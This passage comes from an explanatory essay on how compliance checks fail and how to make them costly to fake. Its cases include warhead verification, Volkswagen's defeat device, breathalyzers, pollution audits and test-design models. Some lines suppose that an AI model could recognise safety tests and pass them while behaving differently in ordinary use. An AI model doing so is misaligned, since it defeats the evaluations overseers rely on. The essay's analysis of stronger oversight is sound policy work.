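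In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method that avoids measuring the secret. The inspector compares an object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons through both and counting the ones that reach a set of detectors. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every total to the same number. The figures below are simplified.

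| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that adds 300, 400 and 500 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees only a row of identical numbers and learns nothing about the design. The owner could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, but the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the object and which on the reference. If the owner prepared one set for the fake, that set would have a 50% chance of being used on the reference warhead and giving the wrong totals. After five rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection would be about 3%.

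The method still works only if the reference is genuine, because two identical fakes would also match. The inspector might therefore pick the reference at random from missiles on active duty, where a country is unlikely to keep fakes.

### Faults in approved software

A matching hash proves that software is the approved version, but not that it deserved approval. Volkswagen's defeat device was part of the software in the cars it submitted for testing, so inspectors who compared that software's hash with the hash in customers' cars would have found a match. Comparing hashes also would not have revealed the breathalyzer fault in New Jersey that could cause a driver's lowest reading to be ignored, because the fault was in the version that police were officially using.

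Slot machine software can also contain faults. John Kane found a bug in a video poker program, and prosecutors alleged that he and Andre Nestor used it to win money from casinos (Ifrah Law's *Taking Advantage of a Video Poker Glitch Can Land you in Jail*). Players can exploit a bug without altering the program, so its hash stays the same.

An AI model that recognises safety tests could also pass every check in this section. Its weights would be identical during the test and afterwards, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that a harmful answer came from the approved model.

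Hashes are still useful after someone discovers a fault. The regulator can remove the faulty version from the approved list, and every copy will then fail its next check, including copies the manufacturer has forgotten or would rather not recall. The inspector can take those machines out of use without understanding the fault.

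## How to make a simple verdict costly to fake

Comparing hashes can help a regulator withdraw a faulty program, but only after someone has found the fault in another way. The checks in the other cases had similar blind spots.

| Case | What mattered | What the check used | How the verdict failed or could fail | Who found out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Pollution on the road | Emissions in a fixed laboratory test | Software recognised the test | Outside engineers, by measuring on the road | Road tests |
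| Breathalyzers | Alcohol in the blood | Alcohol in the breath | Software fault, skipped calibration step, withheld records | The maker's own expert, police supervisors, defence lawyers | Court conditions on software, calibration and disclosure |
| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Pollution from the plant | The auditor's reported reading | Auditors reported false readings | Researchers who repeated the measurements | Random assignment, fixed fees, back-checks |
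| AI servers | Whether the buyer still had the chips | Number of machines and their stickers | Dummies, according to prosecutors | US investigators, who have not explained how | Switching on a random sample, signed replies from chips |
| New York's bias audits | Fair treatment of applicants | Published impact ratios | Employers decided that the law did not cover them | Academic researchers and state auditors | Declarations from all large employers (proposed) |
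| Frontier safety evaluations | Chance of catastrophic harm | A risk rating | The rating left out why the risk was low | Outside evaluators with fuller access | Ratings that lapse when their assumptions fail (proposed) |
| AI models under test | Behaviour in ordinary use | Behaviour in the test | A model may recognise the test | Researchers who measured this ability | Realistic tests, observation after release |
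| Software in use | Whether it is the approved version | A matching hash | A state employee rigged the inspectors' laptops | Police and the state's laboratory, after a suspicious jackpot claim | Read-only devices, attestation |

The routine check did not expose its own failure in any of these cases. A check that repeats the same measurement under the same conditions will usually repeat the same mistake. The closest exceptions came from other staff in the same organisation, such as the New Jersey police supervisors who caught the trooper and the Supermicro compliance staff who questioned the growing orders. These eight cases can't show how often checks fail, because a check that catches its own errors rarely leads to a lawsuit or a research paper.

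The remedy depends partly on whether someone is cheating. An accidental fault does not adapt while engineers look for it, so a second instrument and good records may be enough. A cheat will study the new check as well. The remedy also depends on whether the object can change between checks, as servers and AI models can, unlike a factory chimney.

People who breathe polluted air or lose a job because of biased software rarely know that a compliance check was wrong, unlike drivers facing a conviction. If nobody affected has a reason to examine the check, the agency has to pay someone to do it.

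### Setting the test mark below the legal limit

Economists have studied how to design a test when the party being tested can fake its inputs. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses car emissions as its main example. In its model, a manufacturer wants approval however dirty its car is, and faking costs more the further the false reading is from the truth. The regulator announces the test in advance and cannot see whether the manufacturer has faked the reading.

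Suppose a pass is worth 100 to the manufacturer and hiding each unit of emissions costs 20. The manufacturer will pay to hide up to five units. If the legal limit and the test's pass mark are both 50, cars that emit between 50 and 55 will pass by faking. The regulator can prevent this by lowering the pass mark to 45.

| True emissions | Pass mark of 50 | Pass mark of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Passes honestly | Passes honestly |
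| 48 | Passes honestly | Fakes three units for 60 and passes |
| 52 | Fakes two units for 40: a false pass | Faking would cost 140, so it fails |
| 57 | Faking would cost 140, so it fails | Faking would cost 240, so it fails |

With the lower mark, every car gets the right verdict, but manufacturers of legal cars that emit between 45 and 50 now have to fake their results too. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it helps the regulator approve the right cars. In one of their examples, falsification takes away more than half of what manufacturers would gain under a perfect test, while the regulator loses nothing.

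The lower mark also makes the readings less informative. Many would now cluster at 45, and an analyst who treated that as evidence of illegal pollution, as in Gujarat, would be wrong. In practice, some manufacturers would clean up their cars instead of faking if that cost less than 20 per unit. The model omits this because it treats the car's true emissions as fixed.

The regulator also has to know what faking costs. If hiding a unit costs 10 instead of 20, manufacturers will hide up to ten units, and a mark of 45 lets through cars that emit up to 55. Volkswagen's software fits the model poorly because, once the company had written it, hiding a large excess cost little more than hiding a small one. On the road, some of its cars emitted more than 15 times the limit, so a slightly stricter laboratory mark would not have stopped them.

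### Sometimes approving a car that breaks the limit

A stricter pass mark cannot stop faking if faking is cheap enough. Suppose that hiding a unit of emissions costs only 1.25, so a manufacturer will pay to hide up to 80 units. To deter faking for every car that emits more than 50, the regulator would need a pass mark of −30, but no car can emit less than zero. Even if only a reading of zero passes, manufacturers can still fake a pass for any car that emits up to 80.

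The optimal test in the model then sometimes approves a car that honestly shows an illegal reading. A car that emits 60 would have to spend 75 to fake a zero, which leaves its manufacturer a gain of 25. If the regulator gives an honest reading of 60 a 25% chance of approval, the manufacturer gains just as much by telling the truth. In general, an honest illegal reading of *e* gets a chance of

1 − 1.25*e* / 100, or zero if this is negative.

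If cars are spread evenly between 50 and 80, fewer than one in five would now pass, instead of all of them. Manufacturers of legal cars still fake a zero and pass. When faking is cheaper still, the best test also rejects some legal cars at random, because a guaranteed pass would tempt even manufacturers of the dirtiest cars to fake. If faking is free and nobody can detect it, the test gives no information.

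Few regulators could adopt this literally, because a court would probably object to approving illegal cars by lottery and public confidence would suffer. A more practical approach is to raise the cost of faking, in which Perez-Richet and Skreta include expected fines and damage to a company's reputation. In the first example, raising the cost from 20 to 50 per unit would let the regulator set the mark at 48, so far fewer legal cars would need to fake.

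### Why detecting fakes calls for a third grade

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a regulator that can see how much faking occurred but not which cars were involved. A test with only two grades makes poor use of this information.

Suppose that 30 of 100 car models are clean and 70 are dirty, and that approving a dirty model does as much harm as approving a clean one does good. The regulator will therefore approve any group in which at least half the models are clean. If the regulator used an accurate pass-or-fail test, the manufacturer could disguise 30 dirty models as clean. Then 60 models would pass, half of them clean, and the regulator would approve them all, doing as much harm as good.

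Now suppose the test has three grades and assigns them partly at random. A clean model gets an A two-thirds of the time and a B otherwise. A dirty model gets a B one time in seven and a C otherwise. On average, the results are:

| Grade | If nobody fakes | If the manufacturer disguises 30 dirty models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 clean: approved | 20 clean and 20 dirty: approved |
| B | 10 clean and 10 dirty: approved | 10 clean and about 16 dirty: rejected |
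| C | 60 dirty: rejected | About 34 dirty: rejected |
| Total approved | 40, including 10 dirty | 40, including 20 dirty |

The manufacturer gets 40 approvals whether or not it fakes, so it has nothing to gain, even if faking is free. Any disguised model makes the B group mostly dirty, and the regulator then rejects the whole group, including the undisguised models it would otherwise have approved.

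The best test in this two-type version of the model has a continuous range of passing grades, but three grades achieve at least 80% of its value to the regulator. The calculation assumes perfect detection of faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect the idea to work with imperfect detection but did not model it. They suggest that a testing agency could report each result with the amount of faking it detected.

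A regulator would not need extra grades if it could credibly promise to reject every car whenever it detected any faking, because that threat would be enough to stop the manufacturer from faking. But the regulator may hesitate to carry out the threat against a large employer or the only supplier of an important product. With the three grades, rejecting the B group is the regulator's best decision when it has to decide.

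### When the tester can misreport

Li and Xu (2024) reach a different result in *Falsifiable Test Design in Coordination Games* because the test's designer in their model can also lie about its outcome without penalty. In their example, a contractor wants to repair a house for a fixed price. If the job has hidden complications, the contractor loses money. If it has none, the owner overpays and would do better with a cheaper solution.

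The contractor's best test is pass or fail. Profitable jobs always pass, and jobs with complications sometimes pass because the test looks for only some complications. The owner accepts after a pass because some complications may remain. The contractor has no reason to turn a fail into a pass, since it would lose money on a job that fails. But if the owner would have refused the job before the test, no result the contractor announces will change the owner's mind.

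A simple verdict can be credible even when the tester could lie, if a false pass would harm the tester. Gujarat's auditors had no such reason to be honest under the old system.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Random selection works only if the audited party cannot find out what was selected. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to a regulator 12 times, while an auditor checks four of the reports. In one version, the company knows the dates of the checks, so it tells the truth on those dates and exaggerates by five percentage points on the rest.

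Choosing the dates at random made no difference when the company learned them in advance, because the auditor still saw only honest reports. When the dates were kept secret, the auditor saw exaggerated reports too. If a company exaggerated in eight reports, there would be only a 1 in 495 chance that none of the four checks fell on one of them. These results come from simulations with invented companies, so they can show how a strategy works but not how many companies use it.

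The overall odds of a check don't need to be secret. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model people who can fake their answers to pass a screening, such as loan applicants. In their one-shot model, hiding the odds doesn't help at a given inspection cost, because applicants respond to the odds they expect, which may be lower than the real ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that secrecy might still help through effects the model leaves out, such as a particular dislike of uncertainty among applicants. Gujarat's experiment used public odds and a private draw.

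The same approach can work for the content of a test. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers it would add new tests. In a letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) warned that the agency could use any driving cycle and conditions reasonably likely in normal use, but did not describe the tests. "They don't need to know," EPA official Christopher Grundler said, as quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

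The new tests produced results quickly. According to an official statement carried by ScienceBlog, they led directly to a second notice in November 2015, covering Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesel engines. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) reports that the new screening also found a defeat device at another manufacturer. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler over diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram trucks. Earlier reforms had mostly increased the number of published tests, from one in 1972 to five, and required carmakers to declare their own devices.

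### Adding a different measurement

A second measurement helps only if it does not share the first one's weakness. Repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test, for example, would have produced a second measurement with the same weakness.

In 2015 the EPA already had a more suitable test, meant for heavy-duty diesel engines, but did not use it on cars. CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on* reports that Volkswagen's software would have failed that test. The agency told its inspector general that diesel cars were too small a share of the market to deserve special attention. An agency in that position may need fewer resources to borrow a test from another department than to invent one.

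The second measurement can be slower and more expensive than the routine one, since the agency needs it only for a sample. It should come from people who lose nothing if the two results disagree. The inspector can then follow a simple rule, such as referring any case where the results differ by more than the combined measurement error.

### Keeping the record behind the verdict

An agency that stores only passes and fails cannot look for patterns in the readings, recalculate a ratio or find out which machine produced a result. Keeping the underlying record also lets someone reopen a verdict years later. New Jersey could not reopen its drivers' results this way because the breathalyzer had discarded the breath samples.

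The record should include the size of the sample, because a company can hide an exaggeration behind a small one. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor flags a report only if it differs from the truth by more than the usual margin of error. For a reported rate of 50%, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of cases in the report. With 1,000 cases, this is 3.1 percentage points, so an exaggeration of five points stands out. With 100 cases, it is 9.8 points, and the same exaggeration passes. Burnat and Davidson test a rule that flags any report with fewer than 500 cases, which an inspector could apply without understanding the formula.

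The record should also show which version of a system produced each answer. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) that a company can sometimes pass a rule by mixing two models that would each fail it. Suppose a rule requires at least 70% accuracy on both medical and legal questions. One model scores 95% on medicine and 50% on law, and another scores the reverse. If the company sends each question to one of them at random, it averages 72.5% on both subjects and passes, even though every answer comes from a model that breaks the rule.

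Checklists with several criteria are especially vulnerable to a company that mixes answers from two models. If the regulator sees only the combined results, it cannot tell the mixture from a single model that scores 72.5% on both criteria. Singh and colleagues show that the regulator could refuse to approve either one, but it would then shut out the company that honestly used a single model. With a record of which model gave each answer, the regulator could score the two models separately.

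### Referring odd results to specialists

An inspector who can only pass or fail a case must decide even when the evidence looks strange. A third option, to refer the case, lets the inspector admit doubt without having to explain it. The EPA already divides its work in a similar way. One group runs emissions tests, another chooses the vehicles and interprets the results, and enforcement lawyers handle cases that may deserve legal action.

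New York's consumer agency could have asked the city's technology office for help with bias audits, but it did not. Triggers for a referral have to be simple enough for a non-specialist to recognize. They could include two measurements that disagree, a missing serial number, too small a sample, or unusually many readings just below a limit. Specialists should also have to respond to referrals.

Burnat and Davidson also simulated an auditor who responds to a gap of more than four percentage points by checking every later report. This worked poorly against the company that knew the dates of the ordinary checks. The company reported honestly on those dates, so the auditor never saw a gap and the extra checks never began.

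Specialists should therefore also re-examine a random sample of ordinary passes. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, gaming left 42 violators among the 897 passes. If specialists reviewed 90 of those passes, they would find about four violators on average. Scaling that rate up to all 897 passes gives an estimate of roughly 40 false passes, far more than the agency would have inferred from its own figures.

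Referrals take time, so agencies may be tempted to reduce them by loosening the triggers. New Jersey did something similar when it let its breathalyzers accept readings that were further apart. If referrals drop suddenly, someone should check whether the agency has changed the triggers before concluding that sites have improved.

### Matching penalties to the chance of being caught

A fine deters cheating only if the cheat expects to pay it. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, faking stops when

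*chance of being caught* × *loss if caught* ≥ *gain from faking instead of acting honestly*.

In one example, with the original figures multiplied by 100, a loan is worth 100 to an applicant. Qualifying honestly costs 60 and faking a statement of assets costs 20, so faking saves 40. An applicant caught faking loses the loan and pays a fine.

| Chance of being caught | Loss needed to deter faking | Fine on top of losing the loan |
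|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 700 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | None |

All three combinations deter the applicant equally well, but they affect honest people differently. If honest applicants are one-twentieth as likely to be flagged as fakers, the 5% policy would wrongly punish two or three of every 1,000 honest applicants, who would lose 800 each. The 40% policy would wrongly punish 20, who would lose 100 each. The average total loss is the same, but a very large penalty can ruin someone.

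Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation rises faster than the penalty, so they favour more checks and milder fines. An organisation that does not bear this harm will prefer severe fines and few checks, which are cheaper to run. Once the checks and fines together are enough to stop faking, further checks only add false accusations.

The risk of large penalties did not deter Volkswagen. By January 2017, the American case had cost it $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties. Outside experts told the EPA's inspector general that they had assumed fines and damage to a company's reputation would prevent this kind of fraud. But Volkswagen's engineers had good reason to think the standard tests would never detect the software. Similarly, an AI company that saw a 5% chance of paying an EU fine of 3% of its turnover would treat it as an expected cost of 0.15% of turnover.

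### Where the choices conflict

Secrecy makes a test harder to prepare for, but people need to know how a test works to challenge its result, as the disputes over breathalyzer source code showed.

The conflict is smaller if secrecy ends when the agency acts on the result. In its letter, the EPA kept the new driving cycles secret, but the emission limits and the definition of a defeat device were public. An agency could keep a test secret until the test is finished, then give the company the procedure, the readings and the calibration records before imposing a penalty. It would have to replace the test afterwards, which costs money. It should never keep the legal standard secret, because a company cannot follow a rule it has not seen.

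Keeping full records can also conflict with privacy and trade secrets. An agency that wants to recalculate a bias audit needs information about individual applicants, and a company may fear that its rivals will see detailed test results. Specialists could examine the records under a duty of confidentiality, while the inspector sees only the verdict and whether the specialists confirmed it. The accused company should still be able to see any record the agency uses against it.

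Agencies also have to decide whether to target the most likely violators or inspect at random. Targeted inspections usually find more violations per visit, but they miss problems nobody suspects, as happened when the EPA decided to pay little attention to diesel cars. The EPA now uses both methods to choose vehicles for its confirmatory tests.

Trust creates a similar difficulty over time, because inspectors with a long list of sites will want to stop checking companies that have always passed. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation, where a bad worker can pay to fake good results. The threat of faking limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can commit to a plan keeps the test the same throughout, even when almost certain what the worker is like. An agency could resist the temptation to stop checking trusted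 companies by reserving a fixed share of its visits for a random draw from all companies, including those with a perfect record.
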